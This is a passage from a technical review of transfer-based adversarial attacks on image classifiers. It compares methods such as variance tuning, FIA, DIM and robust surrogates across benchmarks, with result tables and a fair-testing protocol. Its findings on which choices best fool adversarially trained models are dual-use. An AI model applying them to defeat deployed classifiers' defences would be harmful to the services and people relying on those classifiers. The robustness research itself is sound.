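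BASES belongs to a family of attacks whose reported success rates are often very high. *TransferBench*, a NeurIPS 2025 benchmark by Brau, Pintor and colleagues, compared eight of these attacks, which use three to 20 surrogates each. Each attack alternates between computing a perturbation on the surrogates and querying the target, using the response to adjust the weight of each surrogate.

The benchmark has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some use surrogates from the target's architecture family, some use surrogates from different families, and others have robust targets. Brau and colleagues compared the eight attacks with simpler ones, such as one that gives every surrogate equal weight and never adjusts anything.

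The simple baselines performed best in every scenario. Adjusting the weights never improved on the equal average, and attackers did better when they used queries only to check whether an image already fooled the target. The choice of surrogates mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Success was high when the surrogates and target belonged to the same family and dropped sharply otherwise. Brau and colleagues describe attacks on robust models as "still an open problem".

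The benchmark's eight attacks do not include variance tuning or FIA, so it does not directly measure their gains. Its results do make it less likely that adding more ordinary surrogates would make either method effective against the models on RobustBench. The BASES results also support this, since ten undefended surrogates and queries did no better on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than LGV did with variations on a single surrogate. Using an adversarially trained surrogate, however, raised the success rates of most of the attacks in Djilani and colleagues' tests by several points.

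### Little evidence on feature attacks

Djilani and colleagues did not test FIA, NAA or any other attack on intermediate features. None of the defended targets in the original FIA paper had undergone PGD adversarial training. None of the evaluations discussed here includes a success rate for FIA against PGD-trained classifiers at 4/255.

*BlackboxBench* comes closest to answering this question. It includes both FIA and NAA, and three of its 17 ImageNet targets are adversarially trained. But when Zheng and colleagues compare budgets, they average each attack's success over all the targets. Because the other 14 are undefended, an attack could fail completely on the three defended targets and still have a high average.

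For most transfer attacks, average success rises with the budget at roughly the same rate. It rises more steeply for FIA and NAA, which are among the best attacks when the budget is large but lose more than the others when it is small. The same is true of DRA and IAA, two attacks that push an image away from the usual appearance of its class.

Zheng and colleagues explain this with a photograph of a dam. At a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255, LGV changes the label to "groyne", a low sea wall that looks much like a dam. LGV only needs to push the image across the nearest class boundary, and it can use any pattern that raises the loss. FIA and NAA have to change the dam's features, but at 0.01 they can't change them enough, and the target model's attention stays on the dam. At 0.04, about 10/255, they change the features enough that the model's attention moves elsewhere.

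One photograph illustrates the explanation but doesn't test it, and the explanation may be incomplete. FIA ignores where the nearest class boundary lies, so a small change in the features can leave the label unchanged even when the attack works as intended. Under either explanation, FIA should weaken more than variance tuning when the budget is cut from 16/255 to 4/255.

Zhao and colleagues tested FIA at 16/255 against two adversarially trained networks, and it made them misclassify between 3% and 4% of the images they had otherwise classified correctly. If variance tuning loses most of its small gains at a quarter of that budget and feature attacks lose proportionally more, FIA's success rate at 4/255 from an ordinary surrogate is probably around 1% or below. This is an extrapolation across different models and surrogates. Running FIA on the RobustBench models would be an easy way to settle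 the question.

### 4/255 or 16/255?

Robustness researchers have settled on a perturbation budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, while most papers on transfer attacks, including both of the 2021 originals, use 16/255. There are reasons for each choice, but this difference alone explains some of the disagreement between the two literatures.

The simplest argument for 4/255 is that a defence should be tested at the budget it was designed to withstand. Djilani and colleagues add that work on transfer attacks has tended to combine large budgets, small architectures and undefended targets. Researchers then drew general conclusions about transfer from the easiest cases.

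Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, object to 16/255 for a different reason. Changing every pixel value by 16 steps can spoil a picture's content, and a spoiled picture may fool many networks even if they share no particular weakness. A high untargeted success rate at 16/255 could therefore measure damage to the picture rather than transfer.

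Djilani and colleagues collected figures for another purpose that bear on this objection. Their attacks include a universal perturbation, a pattern that the attacker computes once on the surrogate and adds to every picture. At 4/255 it fools the undefended ResNet-50 on 8.89% of pictures, about an eighth of VMI-FGSM's rate. At 16/255 it fools the same network on 70.78%, three quarters of VMI-FGSM's rate. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, its success rate rises from 54% of VMI-FGSM's at the smaller budget to 70% at the larger. So at 16/255, an attacker can achieve most of VMI-FGSM's success rate without tailoring the perturbation to the picture. Success at that budget is therefore weak evidence of a well-aimed perturbation, though this doesn't prove that the cause is mere distortion, because a universal pattern may exploit a weakness that the networks share.

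The first argument for 16/255 is that an attacker who cannot see the target's gradients will choose worse directions than one who can, and needs a larger budget to compensate. A real attacker also has no reason to stay within 4/255. The perturbation only has to escape notice, and if no person will inspect the image, even that limit disappears. A defender who knows only that a model is robust at 4/255 doesn't know how it will handle a slightly noisier image, and PubDef shows that it can do very badly.

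The small budget also creates a practical problem, because good and poor attacks can't be distinguished when they all score between 0.4% and 3%. VMI-FGSM and MI-FGSM look identical on Swin-L at 4/255 and differ by half at 16/255. Anyone trying to improve transfer to robust models needs a test that makes improvement visible. Wang, Zheng and colleagues run into the same difficulty with targeted attacks and advise against 4/255 as the main test there, because nearly every attack scores close to zero.

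Their proposed protocol is a compromise, with an untargeted main test at 4/255 and a targeted second test at 16/255. The second test is targeted because general damage to an image seldom produces the attacker's chosen label. They also count only images that every compared system classifies correctly before the attack. This removes clean error but not the effect of distortion, because an image classified correctly when clean can still be too damaged to recognise at 16/255.

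Adversarial training is a strong defence against attacks from ordinary surrogates at both budgets. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 loses 2% of its correct answers to VMI-FGSM at 4/255 and 14% at 16/255, while its undefended counterpart loses 67% and 95%. The choice of budget matters more for judging the attacks than for judging the defence, because variance tuning's improvement on adversarially trained models is measurable at 16/255 but indistinguishable from noise at 4/255.

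## How much of the gain is left when attacks are compared on equal terms?

Researchers who compare transfer attacks nearly always give each attack the same perturbation budget, but seldom the same amount of computation. The simplest unit of computation is one gradient, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) lists the usual settings for many attacks, which imply the following gradient totals.

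| Attack | Gradients before the first step | Gradients per step | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, DIM, TIM | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| FIA | 30 | 1 | 40 |
| Admix | 0 | 15 | 150 |
| BSR | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| VMI-FGSM | 0 | 21 | 210 |
| PGN | 0 | 40 | 400 |

BSR, short for block shuffle and rotation, cuts the picture into blocks and averages gradients over 20 rearranged copies. VMI-FGSM needs 21 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM. (It never uses the correction from its last step, so 190 would be enough.)

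A comparison between VMI-FGSM and MI-FGSM therefore mixes several effects. VMI-FGSM averages many gradients where MI-FGSM uses one, computes them at noisy copies of the image, and applies the result as a correction at the next step. If averaging 20 extra gradients of almost any kind helps an attack transfer, then a large gain over MI-FGSM is weak evidence that the noise or the correction helps. To isolate the effect of variance tuning, the baseline attack also needs to use about 21 gradients per step.

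### Extra steps or extra copies?

Giving MI-FGSM more computation by running it for longer doesn't help. When Liu and Wang raised the number of steps from 10 to 300, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%.

Zhao and colleagues found the same with MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, a variant that looks ahead along the latest gradient only. Success levelled off within ten steps for all three, and further steps sometimes lowered it, including against a vision transformer and PubDef. Other kinds of attack were still improving at ten steps, so Zhao and colleagues ran those for fifty. Giving every attack the same number of steps can therefore favour some over others.

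Extra gradients are more useful when they come from extra copies of the picture at each step than when they come from extra steps. Liu and Wang's own method, LI-Boost, shifts the perturbation by a few pixels without moving the picture, and averages the gradients for 30 random shifts. With 300 gradients spread over ten steps, it beat MI-FGSM run for 300 steps on every network they tested. They concluded that LI-Boost's gains come from shifting the perturbation, not from the extra computation.

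That conclusion is too strong. The test shows that 300 gradients do more good as copies than as steps, but it doesn't compare shifted copies with any other kind. Liu and Wang's other results allow a rough comparison, and it goes against LI-Boost. With Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, VMI-FGSM used 210 gradients and beat LI-Boost's 300 on all eight targets. (Xiaosen Wang is an author of both attacks.)

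### The same number of copies for every attack

Zhao and colleagues class variance tuning as an input augmentation, like DIM, TIM, SIM and Admix. All five change the image before taking the gradient, and variance tuning does so by adding random noise. Zhao and colleagues think the newer methods had an unfair advantage in earlier papers, because SIM, variance tuning and Admix average over several copies of the image, but their designers compared them with single-copy versions of DIM and TIM.

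Giving both attacks the same number of copies can reverse their ranking. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded on 68.62% of pictures, while DIM succeeded on 65.38% with one copy and 76.46% with 20.

In their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues reduced each attack to its core technique and ran it for fifty steps with five copies per step, for a total of 250 gradients. The table shows results from ResNet-50 at two perturbation budgets. It also includes MI-FGSM, run for ten steps with one gradient per step, for reference.

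| Attack | DenseNet-121, 16/255 | Inception-v3, 16/255 | ViT-B/16, 16/255 | DenseNet-121, 8/255 | Inception-v3, 8/255 | ViT-B/16, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 91.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| TIM | 96.9% | 63.0% | 34.5% | 85.6% | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Variance tuning | 95.4% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 76.7% | 41.1% | 18.0% |
| SIM | 93.8% | 61.8% | 29.5% | 74.4% | 40.4% | 16.3% |
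| Admix | 86.7% | 53.4% | 26.5% | 71.7% | 36.2% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 85.7% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 67.2% | 39.4% | 17.3% |

DIM, the oldest of the five attacks, ranks first in every column. Its lead over variance tuning is small at 16/255, where both attacks are close to the ceiling on DenseNet-121, but reaches 15 points on that model at 8/255. At the smaller budget, MI-FGSM comes within two points of variance tuning on Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16 with one twenty-fifth as many gradients, so momentum evidently helps a lot for little computation. The version of variance tuning in the table omits momentum, so the results measure the effect of averaging rather than the complete attack.

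Zhao and colleagues suggest that DIM performs best because it varies the picture most. They measured how far each transformation moves the network's score for its top label, and got 0.23 for DIM, 0.0017 for TIM, 0.00039 for SIM, 0.000091 for variance tuning and −0.035 for Admix. This measure fits DIM's success but little else. SIM's score is about four times that of variance tuning, yet variance tuning does better in all six columns. The negative value for Admix suggests that they averaged signed changes. If so, noise that raised the score on one copy and lowered it on the next would get a value near zero, however much variety it added.

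DIM's advantage over variance tuning also appears only on targets that are easy to fool. The two attacks are within half a point of each other against the two networks adversarially trained with a limit on how much each pixel can change, and variance tuning leads by three points against DiffPure.

In the same study, FIA used 80 gradients, about a third of DIM's total, so extra computation can't explain its leads over DIM. At 16/255, it led by 19 points on Inception-v3 and 25 on ViT-B/16. At 8/255, it led by 12 points on Inception-v3 and five or six on ViT-B/16, but DIM did better on DenseNet-121.

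### One resized copy against twenty noisy ones

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues does not equalise computation, but it allows a similar comparison on defended targets because it includes both DIM and DEM (which averages over several copies resized by different factors). The first column of results is again the average over seven undefended networks.

| Attack | Copies per step | Undefended (average) | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
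|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 1 | 50.9% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 54.6% | 41.9% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 61.3% | 22.9% |
| DEM | Several | 76.4% | 45.5% | 74.8% | 36.0% | 59.3% | 35.6% |

Resizing one copy of the image raised MI-FGSM's average success rate on the undefended networks by nearly 17 points with almost no extra computation. Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) raised it by 20 points but needed 21 times as many gradients. DEM, which averages over several resized copies, leads on every target except NRP. Assuming the adversarially trained network has a clean error of 38.4%, DEM makes it misclassify about 11.5% of the images it would otherwise get right, compared with 5.7% for VMI-FGSM. Resizing copies therefore seems to work better than adding noise to them, even on most of these defended targets.

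This ranking also depends on the surrogate. In Liu and Wang's tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, VMI-FGSM beat one-copy DIM on all eight targets, but only by 1.3 to 4.0 points. With the transformer Swin as the surrogate, DIM won on all eight, by 2.3 to 10.8 points. With a network they abbreviate as FSNet, DIM did no better than plain MI-FGSM, and VMI-FGSM beat DIM by 17 points or more.

Wang and colleagues themselves complain of unfair comparisons, pointing out that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM fail to beat it, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM. But VMI-FGSM uses 21 times as much computation as these two, which compute one gradient per step, so it is fairer to compare them with MI-FGSM, the attack they were meant to improve. Averaged over all the benchmark's networks and defences, AI-FGTM scores 36.3%, slightly below MI-FGSM's 38.3%, and AdaMSI-FGM scores slightly above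 it at 39.9%.

### What is left of variance tuning without the noise?

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) separated the parts of variance tuning more directly. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, tests more than 30 attacks on ten undefended networks: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Each network serves in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as targets. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and the iterative attacks take 100 steps of 1/255.

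All ten networks correctly classify all 5,000 of the benchmark's pictures before an attack. Li and colleagues report the targets' remaining accuracy afterwards, so the attack's success rate is 100% minus that accuracy.

They treated variance tuning as a combination of noise, averaging and a correction formula. As a baseline, they kept the noise and the number of gradients but dropped the formula, which leaves a plain average over noisy copies. The plain average transferred better than variance tuning, both when the test limited the change to each pixel value and when it limited the overall length of the perturbation instead.

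This suggests that Wang and He's one-step delay adds nothing, and that the gain comes from the noise and the averaging, as in Wu and colleagues' 2018 attack. The two attacks may also have differed in noise radius, because the benchmark usually uses one perturbation budget in each direction, while variance tuning kept its published radius of 1.5 budgets. That difference should have favoured variance tuning, since 1.5 was the best radius on undefended networks in Wang and He's tests.

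### FIA and NAA on top of a stronger optimiser

Feature attacks usually look best when compared with a weak baseline such as I-FGSM. Li and colleagues asked whether these attacks would still add anything to a stronger baseline, and searched for the best combination of simple techniques. They allowed only one altered copy of the image per step, which limits the computation to 100 gradients, less than half as many as VMI-FGSM uses.

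At every step, the winning combination adds uniform noise to the image, deletes half of the perturbation's 16 by 16 patches at random, resizes and pads the result, and shifts it by up to three pixels. The gradient then goes into PI-FGSM's momentum loop. Averaged over all ten surrogates, this combination had a success rate of 57.6%, compared with 8.4% for I-FGSM.

No single change comes close to explaining that. Noise alone brought I-FGSM's success rate to 10.7%, rescaling the pixel values brought it to 11.7%, and momentum brought it to 12.4%. Adding SIM to the best combination lowered success to 56.9%, and adding Admix lowered it to 55.9%, perhaps because the images no longer resembled anything the surrogate had learned from.

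Li and colleagues then added FIA and NAA to both optimisers. They did not add variance tuning, whose noise the stronger optimiser already includes. Each figure below is an average over the ten surrogates.

| Targets and budget | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with FIA | I-FGSM with NAA | Strong optimiser | Strong with FIA | Strong with NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine undefended networks, 8/255 | 8.4% | 19.9% | 27.4% | 57.6% | 45.9% | 57.4% |
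| Nine undefended networks, 16/255 | 16.3% | 35.9% | 55.3% | 77.3% | 63.5% | 77.1% |
| Fifteen further networks, 8/255 | 6.6% | 16.5% | 20.7% | 47.4% | 37.1% | 46.5% |
| Three adversarially trained networks, 8/255 | 3.8% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.7% |

FIA more than doubles I-FGSM's success on undefended networks, but it makes the strong optimiser worse. NAA more than triples I-FGSM's success at 8/255 but barely changes the strong optimiser's. Much of the gain from these attacks on undefended networks therefore overlaps with the gain from random changes to the picture, which take less effort.

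The average slightly understates FIA's performance, because some of its losses come from source networks unlike those it was designed on. Adding FIA to the strong optimiser cut success at 8/255 from 47.0% to 23.1% with EfficientNetV2-M as the source network, but only from 64.3% to 61.8% with ResNet-50. Success stayed at about 41.5% with Inception-v3.

Li and colleagues tuned FIA's layer separately for each optimiser, and the best layers suggest why the methods overlap. In ViT-B, the best layer was the second of twelve blocks with I-FGSM and the last with the strong optimiser. In ResNet-50 and most of the other models, the best layer also moved close to the output. Attacking the middle layers avoids overfitting to the surrogate's late layers, and random changes to the picture probably do too. With that protection, an attacker has less reason to avoid layers near the output.

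Zhao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about combinations. When they added DIM or momentum to attacks of another kind, the ranking within each kind hardly changed. But they added one technique at a time and only compared similar attacks, so FIA could easily stay ahead of other feature attacks and still lose its advantage over an attack on the output.

### FIA against models from RobustBench

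The last row of the table comes from an appendix, where Li and colleagues attacked adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and ViT-B, all from RobustBench. There is little other evidence on how well feature attacks work against such models. They don't report the models' clean error, but the lowest error under any attack was 2.8%, so clean error is probably about the same or slightly lower.

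If it is 2.8%, then I-FGSM turns about 0.9% of the correct answers into wrong ones, the strong optimiser 2.5%, and the strong optimiser with NAA 3.0%. Adding FIA raises I-FGSM's success rate by half a point and lowers the strong optimiser's by about a quarter of a point. These low rates at 8/255 fit the earlier estimate that FIA's success rate at 4/255 would be around 1% or less.

Comparing attacks on equal terms matters much less for these defended models than for undefended networks, because a better optimiser raises success by only 1.5 percentage points on the defended models, compared with 49 points on undefended ones.

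### The target's ordinary resizing and cropping

A deployed classifier seldom receives a picture exactly as the attacker made it. The usual software for ResNet-50, for example, resizes a picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 by 224 before classifying it. These steps disturb a perturbation much as a weak defence would, although they are not a defence. Li and colleagues found that many papers had tested attacks without either step, or with resizing but no cropping.

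Li and colleagues measured the effect of the targets' normal image processing, using I-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The success rate was 13.8% without this processing and 12.2% with it, so leaving it out inflated the result by about an eighth. Other attacks and surrogates showed the same pattern. The attacker can't copy this processing without knowing the target, and Li and colleagues advise resizing pictures for the surrogate without cropping them.

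### Copies are cheap for an offline attacker

One could object that equal computation is the wrong standard for judging variance tuning, because a transfer attacker works offline and has no deadline. Such an attacker will use 210 gradients instead of ten if they produce a better adversarial image.

The attacks take little time to run. On a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090, Liu and Wang measured 0.37 seconds per picture for MI-FGSM and 2.97 seconds for LI-Boost, which computes 30 times as many gradients. BSR computed its 200 gradients in only 0.79 seconds, probably because the card can process many copies at once. For 1,000 pictures, that is about six minutes with MI-FGSM, 13 with BSR and 50 with LI-Boost. Even BSR combined with LI-Boost, at 15.21 seconds per picture, would take a little over four hours.

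This is a good argument for using many copies, but a poor one for variance tuning in particular. An attacker who uses DIM can add copies just as easily, and DIM was still ahead when both attacks had 20. An attacker with unlimited time should want to know which method is best once every method has all the gradients it can use, and comparing attacks at equal counts is a step towards finding out.

The better argument for variance tuning is that noise improves other techniques. The ten best combinations in Li and colleagues' search all include noise, and OPS, which did so well against defended networks, also combines noise with transformations. LI-Boost gains from variance tuning too. When attacks were transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, it reached 43.8% with MI-FGSM and 52.5% with VMI-FGSM, though the VMI-FGSM version needs many more gradients.

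Wang and He's results with CTM are harder to interpret. Variance tuning improved on CTM alone, but it also multiplied the computation by about 21, and none of these studies tested CTM with the same number of extra copies but without the noise.

A method can still improve on a strong baseline, although FIA did not on average. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the skip gradient method, which gives more weight to gradients that bypass a network's blocks, raised the strong optimiser's success rate from 64.3% to 68.0%.

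### How to run a fair test on a defended target

None of these studies applies all the necessary controls to a defended target. Zhao and colleagues matched the number of copies and reported clean errors, but their defence results came from one main surrogate. Li and colleagues used ten surrogates without reporting clean error for the adversarially trained targets. A better test would match the number of copies, use several surrogates and report the defended targets' clean errors.

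1. Give every attack the same number of gradients, say 210 per picture. The closest rival for VMI-FGSM is then momentum with a plain average of 21 noisy copies, which isolates the correction. Momentum with 21 resized copies would test the choice of noise. FIA could spend 30 gradients on its weights and the rest on ten steps with 18 noisy copies each, which would also test whether it combines well with averaging.

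2. Plot success against the number of steps for each attack. Zhao and colleagues recommend this because a single number can hide an attack that has not finished improving or one that has passed its best. MI-FGSM, for instance, should be free to stop at ten steps if the other 200 gradients only do harm.

3. Run the unaltered pictures through the target first, with its normal resizing and cropping, and report the clean error. Then count how many correct answers each attack changes, and how many pictures one attack fooled and the other didn't. On 1,000 pictures, a success rate of 4% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a gain of half a point over another attack may be chance. Repeating the random attacks would help too. In Zhao and colleagues' five repeats, their success rates had standard deviations of up to 1.3 points.

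4. Fix every setting before touching the target. That includes FIA's layer and mask probability, the radius of the noise and the number of steps. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on 500 separate pictures, then checked the results on fifteen networks that had played no part in the tuning. For a defended target, the practice networks should have defences as well, but not the target's own weights.

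5. Repeat the test from several surrogates with different designs. On top of I-FGSM, FIA beat NAA from ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and NAA beat FIA from the other eight networks in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Anyone who had tested only ResNet-50, the most common choice in this literature, would have picked the attack that usually loses.

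## Does a robust surrogate help more than a better attack algorithm?

Nearly all the attacks described so far used an ordinary surrogate, even when the target was adversarially trained. An attacker can just as easily download an adversarially trained network and compute the perturbation on that, using the same number of gradient computations.

Against adversarially trained targets, using a robust surrogate helps more than any improvement to the attack algorithm that researchers have tested at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Studies disagree on whether it helps or hurts against ordinary targets, mostly because they use different perturbation budgets.

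### One architecture, trained two ways

Djilani and colleagues ran nine attacks from two versions of WideResNet-101-2, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. They also ran BASES and TREMBA, which use several surrogates, with and without robust networks among them. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and the success rates again count only changed predictions. Each cell below gives the rate from the ordinary surrogate, then the robust one.

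| Target | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | VNI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 51.62%, 15.96% | 61.22%, 16.47% | 61.10%, 16.51% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.98%, 12.44% | 1.29%, 12.54% | 1.35%, 12.34% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.60%, 9.67% | 0.70%, 9.71% | 0.80%, 9.46% |
| Swin-L | 0.51%, 8.94% | 0.74%, 8.95% | 0.74%, 8.89% |
| Mixture | 2.00%, 7.59% | 2.51%, 7.54% | 2.45%, 7.57% |

Averaged over the four defended targets, the robust surrogate adds 8.4 points to VMI-FGSM and 8.2 to VNI-FGSM. Variance tuning adds 0.3 points to MI-FGSM with the ordinary surrogate and 0.03 with the robust one. An attacker who already has a robust surrogate therefore gains nothing measurable from variance tuning at this budget.

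Across all 11 attacks, the robust surrogates add about 6.5 points on average against defended targets but lose about 35 points against the undefended ResNet-50. VMI-FGSM loses nearly 45 points against ResNet-50.

The defended models still withstand most of these attacks, but they look much less secure when the surrogate is robust. AutoAttack showed that at least 25.98% of images have a perturbation that fools Swin-L. VMI-FGSM finds such a perturbation for about one in 35 of those images with the ordinary surrogate and about one in three with the robust one. With the robust surrogate, even plain MI-FGSM slightly outperforms the Square attack on Swin-L (8.94% against 8.65%), although only Square queries the target.

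The mixture of a robust and an ordinary network was the easiest of the defended targets to fool from an ordinary surrogate. From the robust surrogate, it is the hardest of these four to fool with MI-FGSM or variance tuning, presumably because a perturbation that works against its robust half does less to its ordinary half.

### What happens when the surrogate loses its robustness

Two other attacks in the study help check whether robustness itself causes the gain. Both create variations of the same adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2. GHOST randomly rescales the network's skip connections, which carry information past some of its layers. LGV retrains the network for five epochs at a high learning rate.

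Djilani and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of ten GHOST and ten LGV variations. The GHOST networks averaged 51.54%. The LGV networks all fell to 0%, so a few epochs of ordinary training had erased the robustness gained from adversarial training.

| Attack from the robust starting network | ResNet-50, undefended | ResNet-18, adversarially trained | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
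| GHOST | 17.95% | 14.15% | 9.23% | 8.16% |
| LGV | 81.34% | 2.78% | 1.60% | 1.57% |

LGV behaves almost as if it had started from an ordinary network. The architecture and initial weights can't explain the difference between the two attacks, because both attacks use the same ones. The attacks differ in other ways, but the loss of robustness is the most likely reason that LGV does so well on the ordinary target and so badly on the defended ones.

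### A simple attack against elaborate ones

Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared robust surrogates with better attack algorithms almost directly. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 4/255, using 500 images that every network in the study classified correctly before the attack. They ran seven attacks using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They also ran two of these, PGD and OPS, using three adversarially trained surrogates with other architectures.

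| Surrogate | Attack | Success on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | PGD | 0.4% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | P2FA | 0.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | MEF | 1.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | BFA | 1.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | OPS | 2.2% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B | PGD, OPS | 6.8%, 8.8% |
| Robust Swin-B | PGD, OPS | 7.0%, 8.2% |
| Robust ViT-B | PGD, OPS | 7.4%, 6.8% |

With the ordinary surrogate, replacing PGD with OPS, the best of the seven algorithms, raises the attack success rate by 1.8 points. Switching to a robust surrogate while keeping PGD raises it by at least 6.4 points, even though the ordinary surrogate has the advantage of sharing the target's architecture.

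Over all 12 pairings of four robust classifiers, PGD has an average success rate of 5.8% and OPS 5.9%. At 16/255, the averages are 37.2% and 48.5%, so a better algorithm helps when the budget is large. The surrogate still seems to matter more. At 16/255, plain PGD fools the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 35% to 41% of pictures when the surrogate is one of the other three robust networks. Djilani and colleagues used VMI-FGSM with an ordinary surrogate and fooled a ResNet-50 with the same training on about 14%. The gap is wide, though the studies used different pictures.

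Attacks derived from FIA work poorly with a robust surrogate at the small budget. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues generated and tested attacks on the same robust ResNet-50, PGD succeeded on 32.2% of pictures, BFA on 8.6% and P2FA on 2.0%. On the ordinary ResNet-50, BFA and P2FA had both succeeded on more than 94%. A robust network's features change little under a perturbation of 4/255, so an attack designed only to change those features has little effect. Choosing a different layer might help, but an attack that rarely fools its own surrogate is unlikely to fool other networks.

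For classifiers at 4/255, most of the weaknesses PGD finds in one robust classifier do not carry over to another. PGD fools the four robust networks on 14% to 42% of pictures when it uses their own gradients, but on an average of only 5.8% when the attack is transferred. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore overstate the danger for these classifiers when they conclude that robust defences share vulnerabilities, so that breaching one may expose the whole family.

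### Nine attacks across 181 models

The largest test comes from Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They collected 181 working models for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, took all the defended ones from RobustBench, and set 18 aside as surrogates. For the robust surrogates, they chose the model with the lowest, median and highest robustness in each collection, as measured by AutoAttack.

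The next table shows how many percentage points four of the strongest attacks added to the average error of 17 defended and 68 undefended ImageNet models at 4/255. Each figure is the total error reported in the study minus the error on clean pictures. The robust surrogate is the median one.

| Attack | Defended targets, ordinary surrogate | Defended targets, robust surrogate | Undefended targets, ordinary surrogate | Undefended targets, robust surrogate |
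|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNI-FGSM | 1.67 | 8.07 | 33.94 | 10.62 |
| PGN | 1.88 | 7.66 | 41.44 | 9.52 |
| Admix | 2.15 | 7.61 | 46.87 | 9.20 |
| OPS | 3.67 | 6.77 | 43.74 | 7.24 |

On defended targets, all four attacks do better from the robust surrogate than any of them does from an ordinary one. The ranking of the attacks also changes. OPS ranks first from an ordinary surrogate but last from the robust one, while VNI-FGSM moves from last to first. The new order doesn't mean much, because Admix leads when the surrogate is the most robust model.

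Before the attack, the defended targets classified 71.66% of images correctly. VNI-FGSM's added error rises from 2.3% to 11.3% of those images, which agrees well with Djilani and colleagues' figures. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the same change of surrogate raised VNI-FGSM's added error on defended targets from 3.40 to 17.19 percentage points.

However, a more robust surrogate is not necessarily a better one. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten more CIFAR-10 surrogates, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking, and used each to attack all the other defended models. For all nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance, so the test rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one.

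Wang, Zheng and colleagues found something similar. Their robust ConvNeXt-B resists PGD best of the four classifiers, but as a surrogate at 4/255 it does slightly worse than the others against ResNet-50 and ViT-B. Some adversarial training evidently matters much more than ranking highest for robustness.

### When the attacker doesn't know whether the target is defended

A robust surrogate helps against one type of target (ordinary or robust) and, at a perturbation size of 4/255, hurts against the other. Fenaux and colleagues modeled the choice as a game in which the attacker picks an ordinary or robust surrogate, the defender picks an ordinary or robust model, and the attacker tries to maximize the defender's total error.

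With VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the attacker's best strategy is to use a robust surrogate about 95% of the time. The defender does best to deploy a defended model about 78% of the time and an undefended one otherwise, which limits the expected error to 36.07%. If the defender has to announce a single choice, the defended model is best, but the error rises to 36.41%. Fenaux and colleagues take this small difference as evidence that openness about a defence can reduce security.

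That result depends on counting errors on clean images. The undefended models make fewer of them (24.22% against 28.34%), which is the only reason to deploy one against this attack. If we count only the errors the attack adds, the defended models do better against both surrogates, and the defender would lose nothing by announcing the choice. A company may well care about total errors, but openness hurts the defender here because defended models are less accurate on clean images.

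The attacker's 95% also assumes that the service is defended. An attacker using the robust surrogate against an undefended service would add 10.6 points of error instead of 33.9.

### Two studies in which robust surrogates also beat ordinary targets

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reached a different conclusion about ordinary targets. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with the standard versions. The transfer test used both versions of four small networks as surrogates and both versions of eight larger networks as targets.

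The attack was MIG (momentum integrated gradients), with a perturbation budget of 16/255. At each step, MIG averages gradients over 20 copies of the image at graded brightness levels, as NAA does for features. It then multiplies the average by the pixel values and passes the result to the momentum loop.

Awad and colleagues report the targets' accuracy on 2,000 pictures after the attack. On average, the ordinary targets classified 78.3% of the clean pictures correctly, and the adversarially trained ones 64.3%. Dividing the drop in accuracy by these figures gives roughly the share of correct answers that the attack made wrong.

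| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | 66% | 80% |

Adversarially trained surrogates do better against both types of target. Ordinary surrogates kept an advantage mainly against closely related models. For example, an attack from the ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for an attack from the adversarially trained version.

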